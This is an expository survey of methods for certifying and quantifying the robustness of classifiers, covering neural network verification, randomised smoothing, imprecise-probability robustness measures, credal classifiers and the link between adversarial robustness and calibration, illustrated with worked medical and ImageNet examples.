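The winner of the 2026 competition for such programs works this way. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. Programs often run out of time before they reach an answer.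 The rules award 10 points for a right answer and none for running out of time, and they deduct 150 for a wrong answer.

Many certification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run with limited precision, which introduces rounding errors. Very close to the boundary, these errors can cause two programs running the same network to assign different classes to the same input.

Another kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score can never change by more than K per unit of distance, the radius is at least |score|/K, which is the linear formula with K in place of ‖w‖. K is an upper bound on the network's *Lipschitz constant*. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually so large that the certificate is useless. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using layers designed to preserve distances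 as far as possible. They trained such networks with up to two billion parameters.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method works with a classifier of any size or design, because it treats the classifier as a black box. It turns the prediction into a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
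2. Classify each copy and predict the most frequent class. The classifier that predicts in this way is the *smoothed classifier*.
3. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is a normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

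The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies are classified "cat" and 10% "dog". The classifier that would lose its "cat" majority after the smallest move is one with a single flat boundary between the classes, because moving the image straight towards that boundary switches the most copies to "dog". A normal variable is more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time, so with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away. An image moved that far is on the boundary, and its noisy copies are split equally between "cat" and "dog". Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

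Many papers use the simpler formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which assumes that the runner-up gets all the other votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula certifies nothing if p_A is one half or less. For example, if σ is 0.5, the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up has probability 0.2, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.18.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate them cautiously from a sample. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image for ImageNet. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of these classifications with a single prediction from a second model trained in advance.

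The number of copies also limits the radius. If σ is 0.5 and all 100 copies get the same class, the largest certifiable radius at this level of confidence is 0.75. With 100,000 copies, it is 1.9. A low certified radius can therefore mean that the developer used too few copies, even if the prediction is very stable.

A certificate can be worthless if it is applied to the original classifier, since the proof covers only the smoothed one. It can also be worthless if the system discards some noisy copies before the vote, such as those the classifier is unsure about. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with one feature and σ = 1. Copies below −1 get class 0, copies above 1 get class 1, and the system discards the rest. For an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19,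 but the vote is tied at an input of 0, only 0.1 away. If the discarded copies count towards the total, the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found false radii of this kind in a published system that filters by confidence.

### How far certificates reach

The usual score for these methods is *certified accuracy* at a radius r, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and certifies to at least r. The table gives it for ImageNet. The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues, and the others from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

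| Smoothed classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best noise level for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| With noise removal, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| With noise removal, σ = 1 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| With noise removal, σ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Much of the progress since 2019 comes from image-generation models that remove most of the noise from each copy before the classifier sees it. More noise still allows larger certificates but causes more mistakes, and accuracy on unchanged images falls from 74.4% to 56.0% when σ rises from 0.5 to 1. The 0% in the table comes from the sampling limit, because 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.6.

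Sun, Mao and Vechev use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image. That choice must also stay the same when the input changes, so the final certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the noise level and the class. Their method beats the previous best method of this kind at radii up to 1.5. It does not beat a well-chosen fixed noise level, since σ = 0.5 does better at small radii and σ = 1 does better at a radius of 2. Its advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii.

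Certificates based on the Lipschitz constant require no sampling and have no chance of being false, but they give lower certified accuracy than sampling-based certificates. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1 is 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of the same type.

These radii are small. If colour values range from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move a single value from 0 to 1, or move 1,000 values by about 8 of their 255 steps each. Even the best classifier in the table is guaranteed to be correct under changes of this size for only about half of the images.

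### Ordinary changes

The radius describes the most harmful change of a given size, so it suits settings where someone might manipulate the input. Because errors in a scan or a blood test are not chosen to change the class, Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimate how often realistic errors would change it. They model the errors that could affect a particular case, draw thousands of altered versions of it, and count how many get a different class.

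One of their examples has a boundary shaped like a corner. In a medical version, a rule predicts "malignant" only if diameter and CA125 are both above a threshold. Suppose each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The three patients below are each 1 unit from the boundary.

| Patient | Prediction | What alters the class | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
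| Diameter 1 above its threshold, CA125 far above | Malignant | Diameter reads at least 1 too low | 16% |
| Both 1 above | Malignant | Either reads at least 1 too low | 29% |
| Both 0.71 below | Benign | Both read at least 0.71 too high | 6% |

The second patient's prediction is nearly five times as likely to change as the third's, although their robust radii are equal. The size of the measurement errors also matters. If the laboratory measures CA125 precisely but the scan measures diameter poorly, a boundary that is close in diameter is a greater concern than one equally close in CA125.

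Scher and Trügler tested this on a network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather data came with ten alternative versions for every hour, which showed how uncertain each value was and how the errors were related. Many predictions almost never changed under these errors, and none changed more than half the time. Scher and Trügler could not have learned this from the distance to the boundary. On two standard data sets, this distance and the frequency of change also ranked some cases differently.

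With images, the gap between the worst change and a typical one is very large. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves such an image by a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. Yet 90% of the noisy copies in that example kept their class, because random noise spreads over all directions and very little of it points towards the boundary.

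Scher and Trügler's sampling method seems usable with many features, although they believe it works only with few, because nobody could explore all the possible changes to an image. The precision of an estimated share depends on the number of samples, not the number of features, and randomised smoothing routinely estimates such shares for images. Describing realistic errors is harder. If a patient moves during a scan or a hospital buys a new scanner, many pixels change together, unlike with independent noise.

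### What counts as a small change

The woman's radius of 0.44 assumes straight-line distance and treats one standard deviation of diameter as equal to one of CA125. If the size of a change is instead the largest change in any one feature, the radius is her score divided by the sum of the weights, or 2.2/7 = 0.31. If only the diameter may change, because the laboratory has repeated the blood test, the radius is 2.2/3 = 0.73. Each number is correct for its own set of allowed changes.

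Straight-line distance also matches human judgement poorly. Raising every value in a standard ImageNet image by one step out of 255 makes no visible difference, but it moves the image a distance of about 1.5, beyond the reach of a certificate for radius 1. That certificate does cover turning a few scattered pixels grey, which anyone could see.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) instead measures distance inside the network, using the features computed just before the final layer. The boundaries between classes are flat there, so a computer can find the nearest one in about 50 milliseconds, even for a large ImageNet network. However, this distance is between features rather than images. Changing a few pixels might move the features a long way, so a large distance to the boundary doesn't guarantee that the class will stay the same after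 a small change to the image.

### Stable and wrong

Researchers test whether a small robust radius helps to identify errors, but a large radius does not guarantee that a classification is correct. For example, a classifier that calls every tumour benign has an unlimited robust radius for every patient, including those with cancer.

This problem has affected research on smoothing, where many papers compare methods by their *average certified radius*, counting wrong predictions as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same class can reach an arbitrarily high average if the developer uses enough noisy copies of each image. They compare it with a classifier that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every image right, on a test set split evenly between two classes, with σ = 1. The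 second classifier's majority vote is always correct, while the constant classifier is wrong on half the images. With 200 copies of each image, the constant classifier still has the higher average, 0.913 against 0.909.

The average behaves like this because the radius grows very quickly as the vote approaches unanimity. Raising the top class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. The same paper found that the leading training methods had improved their averages by concentrating on easy images, and that on hard images they did worse than plain training with noise.

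Robustness is meant to cover only changes that leave the right answer the same. By that standard, the constant classifier's radius is a defect, because a good classifier would change its answer once the features described a different kind of tumour. Even so, a large radius is not evidence that the answer is correct. If the constant classifier calls a malignant tumour benign, it will also do so after every small change that leaves the tumour malignant, and will pass a test restricted to such changes with a wrong answer.

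The restriction is also difficult to apply, because someone must know where the right answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show what can happen when the allowed changes are too broad. They made small changes to images so that human labellers assigned them to a different class, but the classifiers kept their original answers. Some of these classifiers were certified to keep the same answer under such changes, so the certificate guaranteed that they would get the altered images wrong. This fault is called *excessive invariance*. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against the usual attacks made classifiers more vulnerable to attacks that exploit it.

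Suppose a few pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and the two images are a distance of 1 apart. If a classifier gets both right, their robust radii can add up to at most 1, because the region around the 3 where the answer is "3" can't overlap the region around the 8 where it is "8". If the 3 had a certified radius of 1.2, the classifier would have to label the 8 as a 3 too. The right radius for an image depends on how close the nearest image of another class is, so a single target radius will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

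The target is even less clear for tumours. Two women with identical features can have different diagnoses, so no distance separates malignant cases from benign ones. At best, a developer could ask how far the features must move before the more probable class changes, but the answer depends on the true class probabilities, which are unknown.

### A radius and a benchmark score

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are shares of a test set, so they do not give the radius for any single input. Two classifiers can both have a robust accuracy of 60% at a distance of 0.5, even if the robust inputs have radii of about 0.6 in one and about 3 in the other.

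For the same allowed changes, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right, 50 of those 80 have certificates, and an attack changes the predicted class of 20 of the 80. Robust accuracy is then between 50% and 60%. Reporting that 75% of the correct predictions survived the attack makes the upper bound look much higher, because the 75% leaves out the 20 cases that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

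*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares these two kinds of figures and finds gaps of up to 30 percentage points. It acknowledges that the denominators differ but still takes the gap as a sign that the certificates are conservative. Its attack also limits the largest change in any feature, while its certificates limit straight-line distance. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the true radii exceed the certified ones.

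Benchmark scores can also hide differences between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits an average robustness score by class for 17 classifiers of small photographs. Cats were the least robust class in about three quarters of the classifiers, and cars were the most robust in ten of the 17. Classifiers with a higher average tended to have a larger gap between their most and least robust classes.

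## How far can the model change before the class changes?

A developer computes the robust radius by changing the patient's features while keeping the classifier's learned probabilities fixed. To measure model robustness, the developer instead keeps the features fixed and finds how much the learned probabilities could change before the predicted class does.

Small errors in several probabilities can together change which outcome is most likely. De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci (2014), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models*, give an example with two events. Event A has a probability of 0.45. Event B has a probability of 0.2 if A happens and 0.9 if it doesn't. The most likely combination is B without A, at 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, followed by A without B, at 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. If you change any one or two of the three numbers by up to 0.06, B without A remains the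 most likely. If you change all three by 0.06, A without B can become more likely, by 0.439 to 0.412. This reversal is possible once all three numbers change by more than 0.05, and a test that varied one number at a time would miss it.

De Bock and colleagues therefore vary all the numbers together. They borrow from the theory of *imprecise probability*, which represents what someone knows with a set of distributions rather than a single one. According to Detavernier and De Bock, Mauá, Correia, de Campos and others later applied the idea to more complex models. In 2025 Detavernier and De Bock named the approach robustness quantification and described it for a broad range of classifiers.

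### A growing neighbourhood

Their classifiers are *generative*, which means they learn a joint distribution over classes and features. The joint probability of "malignant" and the woman's six feature values is the share of all patients who have both. The classifier predicts the class with the highest joint probability. This class also has the highest probability given her features, since the two probabilities differ only by a factor that is the same for every class.

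The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with the learned distribution p.
2. Build a neighbourhood from every mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution at all. In other words, a share 1 − ε of patients follow the learned distribution and the rest can follow any other.
3. Increase ε from 0 until at least one distribution in the neighbourhood no longer puts the original class strictly ahead. That value of ε is the robustness of the prediction.

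Statisticians call this kind of mixing *ε-contamination*. Nobody has to search through the neighbourhood, because the most damaging q is easy to find. It gives all its probability to patients who have exactly this woman's features and belong to the runner-up class. Let p₁ and p₂ be the learned joint probabilities of the top two classes, and D the difference between them. After the mixing, the predicted class has (1 − ε)p₁ and the runner-up has (1 − ε)p₂ + ε. They tie when (1 − ε)D = ε, so

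robustness = D/(1 + D).

Detavernier and De Bock call this formula the *global* measure because it comes from changing the whole joint distribution at once. The measure is at most 0.5, since D is at most 1.

### Two patients with the same class probabilities

Suppose a classifier gives two patients the same probabilities, 0.8 for "malignant" and 0.2 for "benign". One patient has features that 20% of patients share, and the other has features that only 0.2% share.

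| | Common features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the features | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Joint probabilities | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.0016 and 0.0004 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| Robustness, D/(1 + D) | 0.107 | 0.0012 |

The two predictions have the same confidence, margin and entropy, but one is about 90 times as robust as the other because D equals the ordinary margin, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, multiplied by the probability of the features.

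This raises the question of whether the global measure captures robustness or just typicality. Counting patients supports robustness, because the rare patient's prediction depends on fewer records. Suppose the probabilities come from 10,000 records, including 20 patients with the rare features, of whom 16 have malignant tumours and four have benign ones. Another 12 benign cases with those features would produce a tie, and 12 out of 10,012 is 0.0012. For the common features, a tie would take another 1,200 benign cases, and 1,200 out of 11,200 is 0.107.

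But the measure can also produce rankings that few doctors would accept. If a patient with the common features had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, D would be 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. A patient with the rare features can't have a D above 0.002, even if the classifier is certain of her class. The nearly even prediction would therefore count as about twice as robust as the certain one. Irrelevant features also affect D. If the hospital added the first letter of each patient's surname to the data, a woman called Quinn would get a less robust prediction than an otherwise identical woman called Smith.

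The global measure is a tolerance, but only for a very specific error, in which every contaminating patient has exactly this woman's features and the opposite diagnosis. The more features a classifier uses, the less plausible that error becomes, and the more the measure reflects how rare the patient's features are. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, note that with a continuous feature the measure is typically zero for everyone, because any exact value of that feature has a probability of zero. The measure can also be poor at picking out misclassifications, as Detavernier and De Bock found on heart scans with 22 features.

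### Changing each part of a naive Bayes classifier

A *naive Bayes* classifier assumes that the features are independent among patients of the same class. For each class, it multiplies the class's overall frequency (its *prior*) by the probability of each feature value within that class (a *likelihood*). Detavernier and De Bock define a *local* measure for this classifier by contaminating the prior and every likelihood separately, with the same ε.

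In the worst case, every factor of the predicted class shrinks to 1 − ε times its original value, while every factor of the runner-up shrinks in the same way and then gains ε. Dividing out the common factors and writing t = ε/(1 − ε), the tie occurs when

(prior₂ + t) × (likelihood₂ + t) × … = prior₁ × likelihood₁ × …,

with one likelihood for each feature. If there are more than two classes, the one that ties first sets the robustness.

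In an example with a single feature, the predicted class has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.9, and the other class has a prior of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.2. The two classes tie when (0.4 + t)(0.2 + t) = 0.54, which gives t = 0.44 and ε = 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31. As a check, contamination of 0.31 lowers the predicted class's factors to about 0.42 and 0.62 and raises the other's to about 0.58 and 0.45, so both products are about 0.26.

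The local measure reduces the effect of rare features but does not remove it. Suppose the classifier also uses a second feature, and this patient has a value that occurs in 1% of each class, so the class probabilities stay at 0.87 and 0.13. Her local robustness still falls from 0.31 to 0.04, because a small contamination can multiply a likelihood of 0.01 several times. The global measure falls much further, from 0.32 to 0.005.

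Every distribution in the local neighbourhood is a naive Bayes classifier, so the local measure doesn't cover the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong. Detavernier and De Bock describe that assumption as often unrealistic. In the tumour example, large tumours may tend to contain more solid tissue, even among malignant tumours. The global neighbourhood includes distributions with such links.

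*Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) develops a local measure for generative forests, which extend random forests (combinations of many decision trees) to describe a full joint distribution. For this measure, the developer contaminates the weights at the branches of each tree.

### Classifiers that learn only class probabilities

Most neural networks are *discriminative*. They learn the probability of each class given the features but not how common the features are, so D is unavailable. Lassance and De Bock extend robustness quantification to these classifiers with a differently shaped neighbourhood, which limits how much the odds between any two events can change.

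The patients with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 show how it works. For "benign" to catch up with "malignant", its probability has to grow by a factor of four relative to that of "malignant". As long as no pair of events has its odds changed by as much as that, the prediction stands. Lassance and De Bock rescale this factor so that it runs from 0 to 1:

robustness = 1 − p₂/p₁ = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁.

The probability of the features cancels out, so the formula gives the same answer with joint or ordinary class probabilities. The patient with common features and the patient with rare features both get 0.75. The measure works with continuous features and with any classifier that returns probabilities.

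The proof also shows that the prediction flips at this limit if only the frequencies of the top two classes change. A doctor could therefore read the factor of four as a tolerance for different base rates. If malignant tumours look the same at another hospital, and so do benign ones, the odds of "benign" against "malignant" there could be almost four times as high and "malignant" would still be the better prediction for this patient.

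With only two classes, however, the formula reduces to 2 − 1/confidence. It ranks patients in the same order as confidence, margin and entropy, so it gives confidence a new meaning but adds no information about which predictions to trust. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose one prediction has probabilities of 0.4 for its top class and 0.1 for each of six others, while another has 0.7 and 0.3 for its top two classes. The first has lower confidence and a smaller margin, but its robustness is higher, at 0.75 against 0.57.

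Lassance and De Bock warn that their measure may favour overconfident predictions. Doubling a network's raw outputs, which squares the odds, would raise robustness from 0.75 to 0.94 without any new evidence. They recommend calibrating the classifier first where possible.

They also use the measure to choose between classifiers. Their method normally uses the classifier that was more accurate on held-out data, but switches to the runner-up when the runner-up's prediction is much more robust. On 11 of 15 data sets, one version of this method was more accurate than always using the best single classifier. After they corrupted 5% of the training and validation labels, it was more accurate on 12. Most of the gains were less than one percentage point.

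### The shape of the neighbourhood

The neighbourhoods so far differ in which errors count as small. Detavernier and De Bock add two more for the separate parts of naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests. *Total variation* limits how much probability can move from some outcomes to others. *Chi-squared divergence* adds up the squared changes, each divided by the original probability, so the same change counts for more if the outcome was rare.

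The choice can reverse a ranking. Take the naive Bayes classifier with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and compare two patients:

- The *clear case* is the patient with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 for one feature and 0.01 in both classes for the other. Her class probabilities are 0.87 and 0.13.
- The *close call* has a value of the first feature with a likelihood of 0.1 in both classes, and a value of the second with a likelihood of 0.99 in both. Her class probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

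| Neighbourhood | Clear case | Close call | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of the whole distribution | 0.005 | 0.019 | Close call |
| Contamination of each part | 0.039 | 0.033 | Clear case |
| Total variation in each part | 0.007 | 0.016 | Close call |
| Chi-squared in each part | 0.0045 | 0.0024 | Clear case |
| Limit on odds | 0.85 | 0.33 | Clear case |

The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Under total variation, the close call is more robust than the clear case, because moving a probability of 0.01 is enough to reduce the probability of the clear case's rare feature value in the predicted class to zero. Contamination can only shrink that probability in proportion to its size.

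Someone therefore has to decide which type of error matters. Lassance and De Bock concede that their choice of distance is "somewhat arbitrary". In Detavernier and De Bock's tests, chi-squared did best for naive Bayes classifiers and total variation did best for generative forests, although some differences were small. They leave open which shape suits which situation.

### What a tolerance guarantees

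The main argument for robustness quantification is that a developer can compute it without knowing anything about the patients at a new hospital. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) consider a neighbourhood of distributions that all give the same class. They describe its size as a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty that the prediction can withstand. Lassance and De Bock state formally that if the distance between the learned distribution and another one is less than the robustness of a prediction, both distributions give the same class.

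A robustness value doesn't measure how far the learned probabilities are from the true ones. Two classifiers that learned the same probabilities, one from 25 patients and the other from 25,000, would have identical robustness values, although the probabilities estimated from 25 patients could be much further from the truth.

A hospital can also be very far away by one measure and close by another. Suppose 5% of the training patients were under 30, and a second hospital treats only older women but is otherwise the same. The total variation distance between the two hospitals' whole distributions is then 0.05. Consider an older patient with the common features from before, whose joint probabilities were 0.16 for "malignant" and 0.04 for "benign". Moving 0.06 from "malignant" to "benign" would make both 0.10, so her predicted class stays the same at any distance below 0.06, and the guarantee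 covers her at the second hospital.

A contamination neighbourhood with ε below 1 cannot include the second hospital, which has no younger women, because every distribution in the neighbourhood keeps at least a share 1 − ε of each original probability. The limit on odds also puts the second hospital at the maximum distance. Yet the absence of younger women does not affect the probability of cancer given the features of the patient being classified. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence that a prediction will change, since the distance counts differences among all patients and not only those who resemble her.

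### Classifiers that return several classes

Imprecise probability is another way to handle an uncertain model. A *credal classifier* takes a fixed set of distributions, the *credal set*, and returns every class that is the most probable under at least one of them. With contamination of up to 0.05, it would return only "malignant" for the patient with common features, whose tolerance is 0.107, but both "malignant" and "benign" for the patient with rare features, whose tolerance is 0.0012.

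A credal classifier fixes the size of the set and returns the classes that remain possible. Robustness quantification uses the same sets, but starts from one class and finds the size at which another becomes possible. According to Detavernier and De Bock, it grew partly out of the observation that ordinary classifiers tend to make more mistakes on the cases for which a credal classifier returns several classes.

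Detavernier and De Bock see it as an advantage that they don't have to decide which ε is correct. This holds as long as a hospital only wants to rank its predictions. If it wants to accept some and send the others to a specialist, it has to choose a cut-off, which is much like choosing the size of a credal set.

Another option is to let the training data determine the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) does this using *relative likelihood*, which compares how well each candidate distribution explains the data with how well the best one does. Suppose eight of ten similar patients had malignant tumours. The best estimate is 0.8, and a probability of 0.5 explains the data about 15% as well. If the set includes every probability with a relative likelihood above 10%, then 0.5 stays in and the classifier can't rule out either class. With 80 malignant tumours among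 100 patients, the relative likelihood of 0.5 falls to a few billionths, and the set excludes it. The set shrinks as evidence accumulates, but there is no reason to expect a robustness value to do the same. The 10% threshold is still a choice, though, and data from one hospital can't show how different the next one is.

A set of classes is also more cautious than a single class, and users differ in how much caution they want. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) point out in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* that few practical tools measure how much precision a person would give up for more accuracy. They propose a procedure that measures this for each user.

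Robustness also doesn't show which class would replace the predicted one. If a patient's probabilities are 0.5 for benign, 0.4 for borderline and 0.1 for malignant, the limit on odds gives a robustness of 0.2. That value depends only on how close "borderline" is to "benign", though a doctor may care far more about "malignant". A large enough credal set would include that class.

The doctor's decision may matter more than the predicted class. If a woman's probability of malignancy is 0.2 and the referral threshold is 0.1, her odds of malignancy are 1 to 4. They would have to rise by a factor of four to change the predicted class, but a fall to 1 to 9, a factor of only 2.25, would bring her to the referral threshold. The same method can measure the robustness of the referral decision if the developer replaces the tie between classes with the doctor's threshold.

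## Does robustness bring calibration?

A classifier can be hard to fool and still give poor probabilities, because a developer can change how confident it is without moving the boundary between its classes.

### One boundary, two levels of confidence

Suppose a logistic classifier has a single feature with a weight of 1. Its score is the log-odds of the predicted class, so an instance at distance 1 from the boundary has a score of 1 and a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Multiplying the weight and the constant by five doesn't move the boundary, because the score is still zero at the same point, and the robust radius is still 5/5 = 1. But the instance's score rises to 5 and its confidence to 0.993, while its entropy falls from 0.84 bits to 0.06.

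Whether calibration improves depends on how often the classifier is right about such cases. If it is right 73% of the time, the original version is calibrated and the scaled one is overconfident by 26 percentage points. If it is right 99% of the time, the scaled version is calibrated and the original is underconfident by 26 points. The two are equally miscalibrated at an accuracy of about 86%.

Scaling doesn't change any predicted class or radius, so accuracy and robust accuracy stay the same. This also holds for temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a number T. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that temperature scaling doesn't change certified radii based on the Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. Dividing the outputs by T divides both this constant and the gap between the top two outputs by T, and the certified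 radius depends on the ratio of the two.

Good calibration does not require robustness either. Suppose a blood marker takes only two values, 0.01 apart, and 90% of patients with the higher value have a malignant tumour, compared with 10% of patients with the lower value. A classifier that returns 0.9 for the higher value and 0.1 for the lower is perfectly calibrated. But if its boundary is halfway between the two values, every patient has a radius of only 0.005.

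These examples rule out a logical link. Real networks might still show an empirical one, since the way they learn could affect both properties.

### Easily attacked images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported a link between robustness and calibration in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They expected one because neural networks are often overconfident, and this overconfidence might be worst for images near the decision boundary, where a classifier should be unsure.

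They tested one network on each of three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class. They then sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups and computed accuracy, mean confidence and ECE for each group.

Accuracy and confidence both rose with attack distance, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the images easiest to attack, and the ECE was close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting might explain this.

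When Qin and colleagues trained the same network several times from different random starting points, the predicted probabilities also varied much more for easily attacked images than for the others, on all three data sets.

Part of the calibration pattern follows from accuracy alone. A classifier's mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most one percentage point on a group of images it classifies with 99% accuracy, but by as much as 40 points if its accuracy is 60%. Accuracy rose with attack distance, so the images that were hard to attack left less room for overconfidence. Sorting the images by another quantity that tracks accuracy could produce a similar pattern.

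Each ECE in this experiment also describes a group of images (1,000 for CIFAR-10). An easily attacked image is more likely to come from a group with inflated confidence, but a confidence score of 0.8 for that image could be too high, too low or exactly right.

Qin and colleagues used their finding to improve a training method called *label smoothing*. Normally, the training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by moving a little of that probability to the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

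Their version sorts the training images into ten groups by attack distance and gives each group its own target for the correct class. After every pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of validation images. If confidence is too high, it lowers the group's target in proportion to the gap. Sorting the training images by confidence would not work, because a network can become almost 100% confident about every image it has trained on.

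The table shows the ECE in per cent. The corrupted images have added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Self-adjusting, one level for all images | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Self-adjusting, levels set by attack distance | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
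| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the two self-adjusting methods, which differ only in whether they use attack distance. Using attack distance roughly halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by a third on corrupted CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. An ordinary ensemble did much better on corrupted ImageNet, although it requires several networks.

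The method trains the network on unaltered images and is not designed to make it harder to attack. Its success is evidence that attack distance helps to locate overconfidence, but not that a more robust network would be better calibrated.

### What happens when a network becomes robust?

The usual way to make a network robust is *adversarial training*, which trains it on images that an attack has altered, paired with their original labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Grabinski and colleagues that adversarial training improved the calibration of ResNets, a common family of image networks. Hesse and colleagues got the same result with similar networks. Three standard networks had an average ECE of 0.2722 on ImageNet, and their robust versions had 0.0876.

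The result reversed with a wider range of designs. In 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained networks, the average calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068. These figures are small because they combine the ECE with a second error that is averaged over all 1,000 classes. The evidence for the rise is weak, since it met only a threshold of p < 0.2, which chance alone would meet one time in five. Hesse and colleagues call it a "trend" in their main text, but in an appendix table they state without qualification that adversarial training impairs calibration.

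Results from *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) suggest why the findings conflict. Using a slightly different way of forming bins, the paper reports calibration errors on ImageNet of 3.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 9.0% for an adversarially trained one. The robust networks in the two papers have similar calibration errors, at 8.8% and 9.0%, while those of the standard networks differ widely, at 27% and 3.7%. Whether robust networks look better calibrated may therefore depend mostly on which standard networks they are compared with.

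Adversarial training does not consistently raise or lower confidence. The robust ResNet-50 was underconfident, since altering the images in a way that only raised its confidence cut its calibration error from 9.0% to 0.9%. On CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues found an adversarially trained network that was overconfident by 7.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling is designed to correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, and would not change either network's radii. The calibration error of an uncorrected network is therefore a poor guide to whether robust networks can give good probabilities.

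In the largest study of this question, Hesse and colleagues compared 326 ImageNet models. They measured each model's robustness as its accuracy under attack divided by its ordinary accuracy, and found no statistically significant rank correlation between robustness and calibration error. Even a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant with that many models, so any overall link must be very weak. Opposite links within different families of networks could still cancel out. Some other correlations in the study did change sign between convolutional networks and Transformers, the two main types of image network.

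Their comparisons of training methods and designs also show no common pattern. In the table, higher robustness and lower calibration error are better.

| Change | Robustness, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12, 0.52 | 0.0056, 0.0068 |
| Larger training set (Transformers) | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.0046, 0.0027 |
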